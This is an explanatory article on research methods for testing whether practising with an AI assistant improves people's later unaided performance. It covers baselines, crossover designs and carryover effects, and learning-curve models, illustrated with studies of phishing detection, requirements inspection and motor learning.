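# Does Working With AI Improve Unaided Performance Afterwards? Learning Curves and Transfer in Human-AI Experiments

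## What it means for AI assistance to improve later unaided performance

Most research on human-AI collaboration measures how well people do a task while an AI system helps them. Fewer experiments measure how well they do it afterwards on their own. Suppose someone sorts emails into genuine mail and phishing (messages that pose as a bank, an employer or a delivery firm to steal passwords or money). With a chatbot commenting on every message, they sort 85 out of 100 emails correctly. Later, without the chatbot, they sort 66 out of a new 100 correctly.

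The 85 is the person's assisted performance and the 66 is the unaided performance. Neither number, nor the 19-point gap between them, shows whether the chatbot taught the person anything. The gap may only mean that the chatbot is good at spotting phishing. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls the difference a tool makes to people's scores right after practice the "tool-removal cost", and warns that despite its name it measures what the tool contributes at that moment rather than lost skill. To tell whether the chatbot taught the person anything, we need to know how well they performed at the start and how well they would have performed after the same hour without the AI.

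### Performance during practice, and learning

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed decades of experiments on memory and movement. They use "learning" to mean relatively permanent changes that support retention (doing well after a delay) and transfer (using what one learned on new examples or tasks), and "performance" to mean what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it.

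Performance during practice can understate or overstate how much someone has learned. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, rats that found no food in a maze for the first ten days made as many errors as rats that never found any. When food appeared on day 11, their errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had found food all along. They had already been learning the maze, though their error counts hadn't shown it. The opposite case, where practice performance overstates learning, matters more for AI. Rohrer and Taylor had people practise finding the volumes of four solids. One group did all the problems on one solid before going on to the next, and the other did the problems in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the second group solved more on a test a week later. A plausible reason is that people who practise one solid at a time don't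 have to work out which formula each problem needs, as they do on the test. A chatbot that points out the odd sender address in an email may similarly let its user skip a step they will need to do when working without it.

By Soderstrom and Bjork's definition, an unaided test given five minutes after someone stops using a chatbot still measures performance rather than learning. The delay matters because it can change which group does better. In an experiment by Roediger and Karpicke, people who read a passage twice recalled more of it after five minutes than people who read it once and then tried to recall it. After two days, and again after a week, the people who had practiced recall remembered more. An unaided test therefore doesn't necessarily show a lasting effect, and its result should be reported with the delay.

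None of that work involved chatbots, but research on chatbots has found the same split. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on generative AI and human skills, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) describe a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to a tutor built on the language model GPT-4 raised practice grades by 48%. Once the students lost access, they scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had never had the tutor.

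### Effects with a technology and effects of it

The education researchers Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* it, which show up later when the person works without it. They called what remains a "cognitive residue". *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a metronome. A pianist may play more rhythmically while it ticks, but this leaves open whether the pianist's own sense of rhythm has improved.

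In these terms, the 85 in the email example includes an effect *with* the chatbot, and any effect *of* the chatbot must appear in the 66. Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on the person's mindful engagement in the partnership. Their argument is conceptual, so experiments are needed to establish whether engagement has this role with language models.

They also asked whether ability belongs to the individual or to the person and machine together. If the chatbot will always be at hand, an employer might reasonably care only about the 85. The unaided score matters when the tool fails, when it is off limits (as in an exam), or when the person's job is to catch its mistakes. Riva and colleagues warn particularly about the last case, where joint results can improve while people become less able to check the AI or do its work themselves.

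### Improvement compared with what?

The claim that AI assistance improves unaided performance is incomplete without a baseline. The baseline could be the person's own earlier score, the score they would have reached after spending the same time practising alone, or the score they would have reached with no practice. The effect can be positive against one baseline and negative against another.

In a hypothetical experiment, three groups take an unaided test on 100 emails. One group then practises with a chatbot for an hour, another practises alone, and the third spends the hour on something unrelated. Everyone then takes a second unaided test on new emails.

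| Group | First unaided test | During practice | Second unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with the chatbot | 60% | 85% | 66% |
| Practice alone | 60% | 67% | 72% |
| No practice | 60% | n/a | 62% |

The chatbot users scored 6 points higher than they had earlier. They finished 6 points behind the people who practised alone and 4 points ahead of the people who did not practise. A press release could accurately report a gain or a shortfall, depending on which comparison it used.

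The first baseline, people's own earlier performance, is the easiest to measure and the weakest. People tend to get better at a task by doing it, with or without help (a practice effect). Even the first test is a little practice, which may explain why the group with no practice gained 2 points in the example. The second set of emails might also be easier. Trattner points out that when two tests use different items, the change in score measures neither learning nor loss unless the researcher has matched their difficulty. This weakness matters for a 2025 study of phishing detection that took a rising learning curve (performance plotted against the number of examples already done) as a sign that language models can teach, because such a curve compares people with their own earlier performance.

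To find out whether practising with AI helped or hurt later performance, researchers need to compare it with practising alone, since people could have spent the hour with the chatbot that way instead. The comparison group should do the same work without ever using AI. If the chatbot gives the right answer after each email and the solo group never learns whether it was right, the experiment compares two amounts of feedback as well as two kinds of practice. Trattner therefore asks researchers to specify what feedback the solo group gets and to give it the same non-AI resources as the AI group.

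Comparing practice with AI to no practice tests the more modest claim that time with the AI is better than doing something else entirely. It can also show learning that a comparison with solo practice would miss. In a hypothetical example from Trattner, people score 70% on a later test after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone, and 60% after no extra practice. The AI's effect is zero relative to solo practice, but the AI users still learned something, because both practice groups scored 10 points higher than the people who had no extra practice.

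Trattner writes the effect of practice as an average difference in scores, which in simplified form is E[Y(c) − Y(k)]. Y(c) is the score a person would get on the later test after one kind of practice, Y(k) is the score the same person would get after the comparison activity, and E is the average over people and test items. No experiment can observe both scores for one person, because nobody can do both activities in the same period, so researchers have to estimate the average from separate groups.

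### The precedent in motor skills

Researchers studying motor skills faced this problem first, with feedback in place of the chatbot. In a typical experiment, a learner slides a handle along a track and tries to take exactly one second, and the experimenter then reports the actual time. More frequent reports improve scores during training, and for a long time most researchers measured little else. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) reports that a 1984 review by Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter found a few experiments that included a later test without feedback. In those experiments, learners who had received feedback on every attempt were more accurate in training but less accurate on the later test than learners who had received it less often.

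Some of those early results had a flaw that recurs in AI research. Two of the experiments gave every learner ten reports in total, so learners who got a report on only one attempt in ten made ten times as many attempts as those who got one every time. The extra practice alone could have produced their advantage. Schmidt and Shapiro held practice constant in an experiment with 48 students and found no significant benefit from less frequent feedback. In a second experiment, 72 students made 140 attempts each and got their times either after every attempt or in summaries of 5, 10 or 15 attempts. Students who got longer summaries made larger errors during training. Ten minutes later, without feedback, the groups did not differ reliably, but two days later the students who had trained with longer summaries made smaller errors. Schmidt and Shapiro suspected that people who get constant reports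 come to rely on them and never learn to notice their own mistakes.

The evidence for this reversal is thin, however appealing it is to apply the idea to AI. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect of less frequent feedback at any time of testing. They judged most of the underlying studies far too small. The reversal may be real for some tasks, but it isn't a general law of learning. Even so, a score that people reach with support cannot substitute for a test without it.

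Physical guidance is a closer parallel to an AI that does part of the work. In a 1968 experiment by Baker, which Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people learned to follow a target with a joystick, some while another person guided their movements. The guided group did better in training and on the first tests. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched, which is close to no practice.

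### Failure to learn and deskilling

The chatbot users in the invented experiment improved from 60% to 66%, but they missed the larger gain they could have made and finished behind the solo group. Deskilling, by contrast, is the loss of a skill a person already had. To show it, an experiment would need a result such as chatbot users falling from 70% to 64% while a comparison group stayed at 70%.

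Riva and colleagues distinguish losing a skill from failing to acquire it during training, which they call "never-skilling". They report a randomized experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Developers with AI assistance averaged about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with about 67% for those without it. Because none of them had prior skill with the library, the lower scores reflect less learning rather than skill loss.

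Their example of possible deskilling involves experienced endoscopists. After they began routinely using an AI detection system, the rate at which they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in colonoscopies without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This before-and-after comparison had no randomized group, so another change over the same period could explain the drop. But these doctors already had the skill, unlike the novices in most short experiments.

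### Terms for reading the results

With random assignment, chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. A later difference larger than luck would produce is an effect of the assignment. Dropouts can make the groups differ for other reasons, for example if the people who struggled most with solo practice skip the second test.

The effect size *d* expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individual scores vary. The developers' 17-point gap corresponds to a *d* of 0.74, or about three quarters of a standard deviation.

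A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in 95% of repeated studies. If the chatbot users' 6-point deficit came with an interval from −11 to −1, chance alone would be a poor explanation; with an interval from −14 to +2, the study could not establish which group had really done better. Trattner insists that a non-significant difference is inconclusive, but people often misread one as proof that the AI did no harm. To claim that two kinds of practice are equally good, researchers should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin.

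For a task like spotting phishing, the percentage of correct answers doesn't show which mistakes people make. Precision is the share of flagged emails that really are phishing, and recall is the share of phishing emails that the person flagged. F1 combines them: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose 40 of 100 emails are phishing and a cautious person flags 20, of which 14 are phishing. Precision is 70%, recall is 35% and F1 is 0.47. The same person could raise F1 to 0.57 by flagging all 100 emails without reading them. F1 can therefore rise after people work with a chatbot because they have become more suspicious, even if they are no better at recognizing phishing. Readers need to see precision and recall separately to tell whether this happened.

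## Reversing the order of the independent and collaborative phases

To see how people perform after using an AI, researchers can have some participants work alone and then with the AI, and have the others work with the AI and then alone. In this design, called a crossover, everyone works under both conditions but in different orders. The AI-first group ends with an unaided phase, but a good score there does not necessarily mean that the AI taught them anything.

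Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, drew roughly that conclusion in the phishing study mentioned earlier.

### The phishing experiment

Tariq and colleagues recruited 34 people for a half-hour session. They needed no security training, but 22 had PhDs and 15 came from computer science. Each person sorted six emails, three phishing and three legitimate. They judged three emails alone and three with an assistant that ran on Llama2-7B, a small language model from 2023 that is far weaker than the models people use in late 2026. The researchers randomly assigned people to start alone or with the assistant.

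They also told the assistant to quote the exact parts of an email that supported its answer, and to reach its own view whatever the user thought. In pilot tests, the models had tended to go along with people's guesses.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| People with the model | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Model alone | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The model's scores match what it would get by flagging five of the six emails, including all three phishing ones. Six emails are too few to tell how good it was. Still, people did slightly better with it than without, even though its F1 was lower than theirs.

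Those averages combine the two orders. Tariq and colleagues also plotted F1 against the position of the email, from first to sixth, separately for each order. F1 rose in both orders, and at every position the people who had the model did better than those who didn't. The researchers took the rise among people who began with the model and finished alone as a sign that working with it may have "instructional value". In their abstract, they go further and suggest that language models can support "long-term skill development".

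A second experiment in the same paper can't help answer this question because nobody worked alone after using GPT-4. In it, 24 people who studied or researched cybersecurity, none of them working analysts, looked for intrusions in records of network traffic. They judged two samples alone and then two with GPT-4, and F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Everyone started alone because the researchers wanted to avoid tiring people on a hard task. Practice on the first two samples may have contributed to the gain in F1, along with the model's help.

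### From a rising curve to a teaching effect

The argument from the phishing curve has four steps:

1. F1 rose over the six emails, including among people who started with the model and finished alone.
2. Those people had no help at the end, so advice from the model at that moment can't explain their rise.
3. Their earlier work with the model therefore made them better at spotting phishing.
4. This improvement could grow into a lasting skill.

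If the model was helping, taking it away should have lowered people's scores. A rise despite losing that help means that something else raised scores by more than the help had. People may have become more skilled, or the emails may have been easier. Even if people did become more skilled, the model may not have been the cause.

But the rise in scores could be due to chance. Tariq and colleagues don't report a statistical test of the trend or the sizes of the two groups. If each group had 17 people, and 80% of a group classified the email at a given position correctly, the standard error (the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value) would be √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 17), or about 0.10. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 61% to 99%. Averaging over the three emails in a phase narrows the interval. Even then, assuming one person's three answers are unrelated to each other,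 a group's score would have to change by about 16 percentage points between phases before chance became an unlikely explanation. The standard error of F1 has no such simple formula, but F1 is calculated from the same few answers.

It is also unclear from the published scores which answers the researchers counted. The smallest whole numbers that reproduce the precision and recall are 102 judgements of phishing emails made alone and 52 made with the model. With three emails per phase, 34 people should have made about 51 such judgements in each phase. Tariq and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they mention people who changed an initial answer after asking the model, so perhaps they counted those initial answers as unaided work.

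The paper doesn't report whether everyone saw the emails in the same order. If they did, and the last three happened to be easier, both curves would rise without anyone learning anything. The mix of emails matters too, because three phishing emails can't be split evenly between two phases. A person who catches 91% of phishing emails and wrongly flags 34% of legitimate ones would fit the published scores for people working alone. With one phishing email and two legitimate ones, this person's expected F1 is about 0.70. With two phishing emails and one legitimate one, it is about 0.88. A fixed order with more phishing emails in the second half could therefore produce a large rise on its own. A random order would remove this problem, and the researchers may have used one.

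The description of the procedure doesn't suggest that people were told the correct answer after each email (outcome feedback). This favours the researchers' interpretation, because it is hard to improve through practice without knowing which answers were wrong. The model did give people information, though. It was right in 79% of its replies, and 98% of them pointed to something specific in the email, such as a link or a sender's address. One participant liked that it suggested websites for checking domain names, and described this as learning from the AI. Someone could quite plausibly reuse a tip like that on the next email.

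But people can also improve without feedback, by getting used to reading email headers or settling on how suspicious to be. No group in the experiment worked alone throughout, so we don't know how much people would have improved without the model. Participants' own reports don't answer this question either. In the questionnaire, 15% said they had learned significantly from the AI, but "somewhat" was also an option.

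As for long-term skill, the final three emails came minutes after the first three, and nobody returned for a test on a later day.

### What the four averages contain

A larger sample alone would not fix this, as a little algebra shows. A two-order experiment produces four average scores, one for each group in each phase. Let p1 be the average unaided score in the first phase, and p2 the average unaided score in the second phase among people who also worked alone in the first. The difference p2 − p1 reflects everything that changes between phases for these people, including practice, tiredness and the difficulty of the emails.

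Let t be the number of points the AI adds while people are using it. Let c be the relevant carryover, meaning how much better or worse people do alone in the second phase because they spent the first phase with the AI instead of by themselves. In Trattner's terms, c is the effect of practising with AI, with practising alone as the comparison activity. It is positive if working with the AI prepared people better than working alone would have, and negative if it prepared them worse.

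| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, then with AI | p1 | p2 + t |
| With AI, then alone | p1 + t | p2 + c |

The natural way to look for learning is to take the unaided score that came after AI use and subtract the unaided score that came before any AI use. That gives

(p2 + c) − p1 = (p2 − p1) + c.

Practice and carryover arrive as a single sum. Recruiting more people would measure the sum more precisely, but it would not split it.

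The rise in the AI-first group's own curve has the same problem. The group's score changes by (p2 − p1) + c − t, so a large enough practice gain (p2 − p1) could raise it even if carryover (c) were zero or negative.

There is a way to isolate c from the four averages, under an assumption. Add up each group's two scores and subtract:

(p1 + t + p2 + c) − (p1 + p2 + t) = c.

This works only if the AI adds the same amount in both phases. If it adds t1 in the first phase and t2 in the second, the subtraction gives c + t1 − t2. An AI that helps beginners more than people with a little practice would make t1 larger than t2, and the difference would look like an effect of teaching.

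The two groups must also start out equally able, and with only 17 people in each, they could easily differ by chance. A researcher who uses the four averages to estimate p1, p2 and t has one number left over. Carryover, a difference in ability between the groups, or a change in the AI's usefulness could each account for it.

Here are some invented scores, in percent correct, for four versions of the world. The last column adds a no-AI comparison group.

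| What is going on | Alone, then with AI | With AI, then alone | Alone throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only practice helps later (c = 0) | 60, then 80 | 68, then 72 | 60, then 72 |
| AI teaches more than solo practice (c = +6) | 60, then 74 | 68, then 72 | 60, then 66 |
| AI teaches less than solo practice (c = −6) | 60, then 86 | 68, then 72 | 60, then 78 |
| Only practice helps later, and the AI adds 8 points at first but 2 later (c = 0) | 60, then 74 | 68, then 72 | 60, then 72 |

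In all four rows, as in the phishing study, scores rise in both orders and people with the AI score higher in both phases. The people who start with the AI go from 68 to 72 in every row, so their scores alone can't show which row is true. Comparing the groups' totals gives the right answer in the first three rows. In the last row it wrongly gives +6, because all four scores are the same as in the second row, where the AI did teach more.

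A comparison with people who work alone throughout resolves this. They score p2 in the second phase, and the people who started with the AI score p2 + c, so subtracting the first score from the second gives c. For the rows in the table, the results are 72 − 72 = 0, 72 − 66 = +6, 72 − 78 = −6, and 72 − 72 = 0. The calculation needs no assumption about how much the AI helps in either phase.

Tariq and colleagues did not compare their groups' totals. The comparison would have been imprecise, because with 17 people per group, three emails per phase and about 80% correct, the 95% interval around c would extend about 22 percentage points either way.

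### Carryover as a nuisance

Researchers designed crossovers for a different purpose, which in medicine is usually to compare two treatments by giving both to each patient. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) explains that because each patient serves as his or her own control, a crossover can in theory match an ordinary trial's precision with half as many patients. However, researchers must assume that the first treatment has mostly worn off before the second begins. The paper cites the statistician Stephen Senn's view that researchers should use the design only when carryover is likely to be minimal.

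Someone who asks whether AI teaches wants the first phase to change people and wants to measure that change. Penn State's *15.2*, a page from an online statistics course, gives educational tests as an example of where crossover designs run into trouble, since what people learn in the first period may affect them permanently. Medical researchers often leave a gap, or washout period, to let a drug clear the body. That remedy makes no sense for learning because, as Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) point out in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, people would have to unlearn what they had just been taught.

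Carryover also distorts the estimate of how much the AI helps while people use it. In the algebra above, the average of the two assisted scores minus the average of the two unaided scores is t − c/2. The more a model teaches, the smaller this difference becomes, because the people it has taught score higher when they later work unaided. If the phishing assistant did teach people, its advantage of about 0.04 in F1 understates its immediate help.

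Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023), in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease*, found this bias in simulations. They gave an imaginary treatment a true effect of 2 points and a carryover of 1, then simulated 4,000 trials with 32 patients each, about the size of the phishing study. Analyses that ignored carryover estimated the effect at 1.5 on average. Adding a baseline test and a carryover term to the model brought the average estimate to 2.0, but in one set of simulations it tripled the variance of the estimate. The chance of detecting the effect fell from about 62% to 43%.

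Their real example resembles learning more than most drug trials do. Sixteen people with Parkinson's disease did three months of balance exercises either before or after a period of usual care. Those who exercised first went from 21.4 to 25.0 on a balance test and still scored 24.1 after usual care. Those who started with usual care barely changed, from 20.6 to 20.2, then reached 22.3 after exercising. Carryover is fairly easy to see here because usual care did almost nothing for balance, whereas people who sort emails alone are still practising the task.

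Li and colleagues and Penn State both warn against testing for carryover and, if the result is not significant, proceeding as if there were none. This two-step procedure produces too many false findings about the treatment, partly because the test for carryover is highly correlated with the comparison of treatments in the first period. If the test does find carryover, the standard response is to discard the second period. The remaining data may still give a usable estimate of how well the AI helps, but the discarded period contains the only unaided scores that came after AI use.

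Finding no significant order effect is even less reassuring when the sample is small. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of tools for supervising several AI coding agents, found no significant differences between people's ratings in their first and second sessions. However, it had only 16 participants, and the paper rightly cautions that this result does not rule out learning or carryover.

Most researchers don't test for carryover. Frattini and colleagues examined 67 crossover experiments in software engineering, all from papers that cited a set of guidelines on how to analyse such experiments. Only about 3% included carryover in the statistical model. Varying the order of conditions (counterbalancing) spreads order effects over the conditions without removing them, but some researchers claimed that the crossover design had dealt with the problem.

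### A crossover that points the other way

A more recent experiment used the same two orders but led to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 computer engineering undergraduates inspect requirements documents, which list what a piece of software must do. The students looked for nine kinds of "smell", or sign of a possible problem, such as a vague pronoun or two contradictory numbers. Half worked alone in the first session and with ChatGPT in the second, a week later, while the other half did the reverse.

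The students detected smells less accurately with ChatGPT. Their F1 was about 8% lower, although the intervals around the two averages overlap. Those who began alone improved by about 12% from the first session to the second, and those who began with ChatGPT improved by about 7%. Broccia and colleagues suggest that relying on the model early on may hinder learning to inspect.

The students who started with ChatGPT and finished alone did better at the end, as did the people who worked in that order in the phishing study. Broccia and colleagues compared this rise with the other group's and concluded that ChatGPT had held these students back, whereas the rise alone could have been taken as evidence that it taught them. Comparing the two groups is better than looking at one group's rise, but neither group worked alone twice. The other group, which improved by 12%, had ChatGPT in the second session,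 so its final score isn't an unaided score.

To get around this, Broccia and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates the change between sessions while holding ChatGPT use and other factors constant. The 12% and 7% come from that model. They can't be the raw changes, because then they would contradict the main finding that ChatGPT lowered scores. In the algebra above, the raw improvement of the group that starts alone exceeds the other group's by 2t − c. If that difference were 5 points and there were no carryover, ChatGPT must have raised scores by 2.5 points.

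As adjusted figures, they imply a c of about −5, meaning that a first session with ChatGPT prepared students less well than a first session alone. The exact size is uncertain because the paper's summary gives 6% rather than 7%, and its results section also puts the improvement at more than 10% in both orders.

One of two other explanations for the gap is that ChatGPT's effect changed between sessions. Everyone inspected requirements for the game Arkanoid first and for Snake second. The gap can't be explained by Snake simply being easier, because both groups would then have gained equally. Suppose, though, that ChatGPT lowered students' scores by 10 points on Arkanoid and only 5 on Snake, perhaps because they had learned to use it more carefully. Comparing the groups' totals would then give −5 even with no carryover.

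The other possible explanation is that the groups differed from the start. Broccia and colleagues matched them on students' self-rated proficiency in inspection and in using language models. They didn't give students an inspection test beforehand, and they acknowledge that they did not measure general skill or motivation. Across both sessions, the group that began alone scored slightly higher. Either negative carryover or slightly abler students in that group would produce this difference.

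The experiment gives some reason to suspect that starting with ChatGPT is worse practice than starting alone, at least for novices on this task. It also has an advantage over the phishing study, because its second session came a week after the first. The researchers describe the week as a washout, but for the students who began with ChatGPT, it made the second session a delayed unaided test. The experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse at inspection than they were before, and it can't show whether a session with ChatGPT is better than no practice at all.

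### Adding the missing group

Some of these problems are easy to avoid. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a crossover that varied both the order of the two programming tasks and the order of working with and without AI, with people randomly assigned to the four resulting sequences. If Broccia and colleagues had done the same with Arkanoid and Snake, they could have separated differences between the documents from differences between the sessions. But everyone in the coding experiment used AI at some point, so balancing the tasks better would not show how much people improve without it.

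*Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) describes this gap formally. In a two-order crossover, nobody works without the treatment in both periods, so the outcome of doing so is never observed. Because everyone switches, a person's condition in the first period determines their condition in the second, and a standard regression cannot estimate separate effects for the two. In one of the paper's examples, which fits AI well, a helpful prompt in the first session changes how people approach every later problem, so the two groups no longer follow comparable paths.

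They suggest randomizing people again before the second period instead of automatically switching them. Some people then work alone twice, some use the AI twice, and the rest switch in one direction or the other. Reed, a biostatistician, attributes these four sequences to a 1968 design by Balaam and notes that they allow unbiased estimates of both the treatment effect and carryover.

To test whether working with AI affects later unaided performance, an experiment also needs a group that works alone in both phases. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with a no-AI group, in which people did better while they had AI but showed no reliable advantage once it was gone.

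Even with the extra group, estimating c to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 490 unaided answers from each of the two groups being compared, if about 80% of answers are correct. At three emails per person, that is 164 people in each group. At 20 emails per person, it is at least 25, but the true number would be higher because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

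## Learning curves over successive examples

A before-and-after comparison gives only two scores per person, while a learning curve keeps the score for every example or small block of examples. Researchers can then see where people started, how quickly they improved, and whether their accuracy changed abruptly when they gained or lost access to the AI.

The jump in accuracy when the chatbot is removed is especially useful for measuring how much the chatbot had been helping. People learn and forget little between one email and the next, so if accuracy falls from 90% to 70% at that point, most of the fall must come from losing the chatbot's help. Comparing average accuracy in the first and second halves of the session would mix this fall with whatever people had learned along the way.

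Different patterns of performance can also produce the same two averages. Someone who scores 60% on the first ten emails and 72% on the last ten may have improved steadily, learned one trick at email 11, or reached 80% and then grown tired. A learning curve can help distinguish these cases, but it doesn't replace a comparison group.

### The laws of practice

Psychologists have plotted practice curves since the 1890s, often with time per trial rather than accuracy on the vertical axis. People usually speed up a lot at first and then less and less. Newell and Rosenbloom made one formula for this famous in a chapter of *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition*, a collection that Anderson (1981) edited. They observed that if you plot the logarithm of the time a task takes against the logarithm of the trial number, you get roughly a straight line. They traced the pattern back to a 1926 study in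 which people drew their way through a maze while watching their hand in a mirror, and argued that it holds for practice of all kinds. This is the power law of practice. Its main rival is the exponential law:

Power law: T = L + G × N^(−r)

Exponential law: T = L + G × e^(−rN)

T is the average time after N trials, L is the lowest time that practice can bring someone down to, G is the gap between their starting time and L, and r is the learning rate. Under the exponential law, each trial closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. Under the power law, that fraction shrinks with practice, so people keep improving for much longer but ever more slowly.

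For example, suppose someone needs 30 seconds per email at first and could eventually get down to 10. After ten emails, they would need about 17 seconds if their time falls exponentially at a rate of 0.1, or about 16 if it follows a power law with a rate of 0.5. After 100 emails, they would need about 10 seconds on the exponential curve and 12 on the power-law curve. An experiment with ten emails per person would be unlikely to distinguish the two curves.

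Much of the power law's apparent success came from averaging across participants. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) recount in *Refining the Law of Practice* that Newell and Rosenbloom averaged the participants' data in each of 15 experiments before fitting their curves, and the power law fit best in all 15. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted each person separately in 17 data sets, and the exponential law fit better for most people.

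For example, two people might both start 20 seconds above their limit. One closes 39% of the remaining gap with every email and the other closes 5%, and these rates stay constant, as the exponential law requires. Their average gap shrinks by 22% on the first email but only 5% on the eleventh, because by then the quick learner has almost nothing left to gain. Learning therefore appears to slow down in the averaged curve, as it would under a power law, although neither person's learning rate changed.

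Averaging also smooths out sudden insights. Evans and colleagues describe experiments in which people checked sums such as F + 9 = O, where O is the ninth letter after F. At first people counted through the alphabet and improved little. Then they became much faster on some items almost at once, apparently because they had started to remember the answers. Neither of the old laws allows for a slow start, so Evans and colleagues added a delay to both. The exponential law with a delay fitted best in a clear majority of the kinds of task they analysed.

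This matters for AI because a chatbot's tip could easily produce a sudden insight. Suppose 20 people each jump from 60% to 90% correct when they learn to read the part of the address after the @ sign, but each learns it at a different email. Their average rises gradually, as if each person were learning slowly. Plotting each person separately doesn't help much when each email gives only one right or wrong answer. Researchers therefore need a model that pools people's answers while allowing for differences between them.

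### A model that counts assisted and unaided examples separately

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers usually model the log-odds of a right answer. Someone who gets 60% right has odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 and log-odds of about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 1.5. An accuracy of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and 80% to about 1.4. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a model can keep adding the effects of practice without predicting an accuracy above 100%.

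Here is a model for an experiment in which people do some examples alone and others with an AI:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty + gu × U + ga × A + h × P

- Ability is how good this person was before the experiment, and difficulty is how hard this particular example is.
- U is the number of examples the person has already done unaided, and gu is how much each of them adds to the log-odds now.
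- A is the number of examples the person has already done with the AI, and ga is how much each of those adds.
- P is 1 if the AI is present for the current example and 0 if not, and h is the immediate help it gives.

The model adapts a family of "factor models" that grew out of work by Cen, Koedinger and Junker (2006) on tutoring software. Their additive factors model has a single practice count for each skill. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) describes several related models, including instructional factors analysis, which also accounts for instructional events other than practice attempts. Treating an AI-assisted example as a separate kind of event gives the model its two slopes, gu and ga.

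Tutoring researchers define success strictly. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of students learning general chemistry, counts a step as successful only if the student completes it without asking for a hint or making an error. A student who relies on hints throughout therefore gets a poor learning curve, even if every final answer is right. Most human-AI experiments, however, count an answer copied from the AI as correct, so the model needs the h term to account for copying.

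In this model, comparing AI practice with no practice tests the claim that "AI teaches" (ga is above 0), while comparing it with solo practice tests the claim that "AI teaches better than practising alone" (ga is above gu). The first claim is weaker, because a positive ga shows that people learned while the AI was there, but not that they learned from it. If the AI never produced a word, people would still be reading and judging emails, and ga would equal gu.

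In this invented example, ability minus difficulty is 0.4 for every email, gu is 0.10, ga is 0.04 and h is 1.5. The solo slope of 0.10 is realistic because Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 educational data sets in which the typical student started at about 65% correct and gained 0.09 per attempt.

| Emails already done | Practised alone | Practised with AI, AI present | Practised with AI, AI removed |
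|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 87% | 60% |
| 4 | 69% | 89% | 64% |
| 8 | 77% | 90% | 67% |
| 12 | 83% | 92% | 71% |

After 12 emails, the solo group's log-odds are 0.4 + 12 × 0.10 = 1.6, or 83% correct. The AI users' log-odds are 0.4 + 12 × 0.04 + 1.5 = 2.38, or 92%. Without the AI, they lose the 1.5 it adds, which leaves 0.88, or 71%.

The AI users look better throughout practice. They also learn something, since they score 71% at the end, up from the 60% they would have scored at the start. But they learn only as much from 12 emails with the AI as they would have from about 5 alone (12 × 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 4.8), and they finish 12 points behind the solo group. At the solo learning rate, they would need about 7 more emails to reach that group's 83%.

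The carryover c from the previous section is 12 × (ga − gu) here, or −0.72 on the log-odds scale. If an experiment leaves the AI on until the end, researchers see only the middle column, where accuracy rises by 5 points and gives no sign of the negative carryover.

### What else can change the slope

The model's reliability depends on its assumptions, and several common features of experiments can produce a slope without learning or hide learning that did happen.

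The simplest problem is the order of the examples, which may have affected the phishing study. If nobody learns anything but each email happens to be 0.10 easier than the one before, accuracy rises from 60% to 83%, just as it does for the solo group in the table. Shuffling the order for each person fixes this. For some purposes, a no-AI comparison group that sees the same emails at the same positions also works, because any change in difficulty then affects both groups. The difference between ga and gu can still be used, even though neither can be trusted alone.

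Ceilings, by contrast, can hide learning. In the table, working through 12 emails with the AI adds 0.48 to the log-odds, whether people are then tested with or without it. That raises their score from 60% to 71% without the AI, but only from 87% to 92% with it, because there is less room to improve. Someone who looked only at the percentages could conclude that people had barely learned anything while using the AI.

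Working in log-odds corrects for this squeeze, but not for people simply copying the AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time and a person always accepts its answer, their accuracy will stay around 90% however much they learn about phishing. The model adds the AI's help to the person's own skill, which is wrong in this case because their skill doesn't affect their answers.

Evans and colleagues note that performance can level off or even get worse during practice, and that the worsening typically comes with fatigue. Rest breaks and good initial instructions tend to prevent these interruptions. In an AI experiment, fatigue could also differ between groups. The AI may make the work less tiring, so its users could start the unaided test fresher than the solo group, which would make ga look larger than it is. The opposite could happen if reading a long reply to every email is more work than judging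 the email. A break before the unaided test would reduce both problems.

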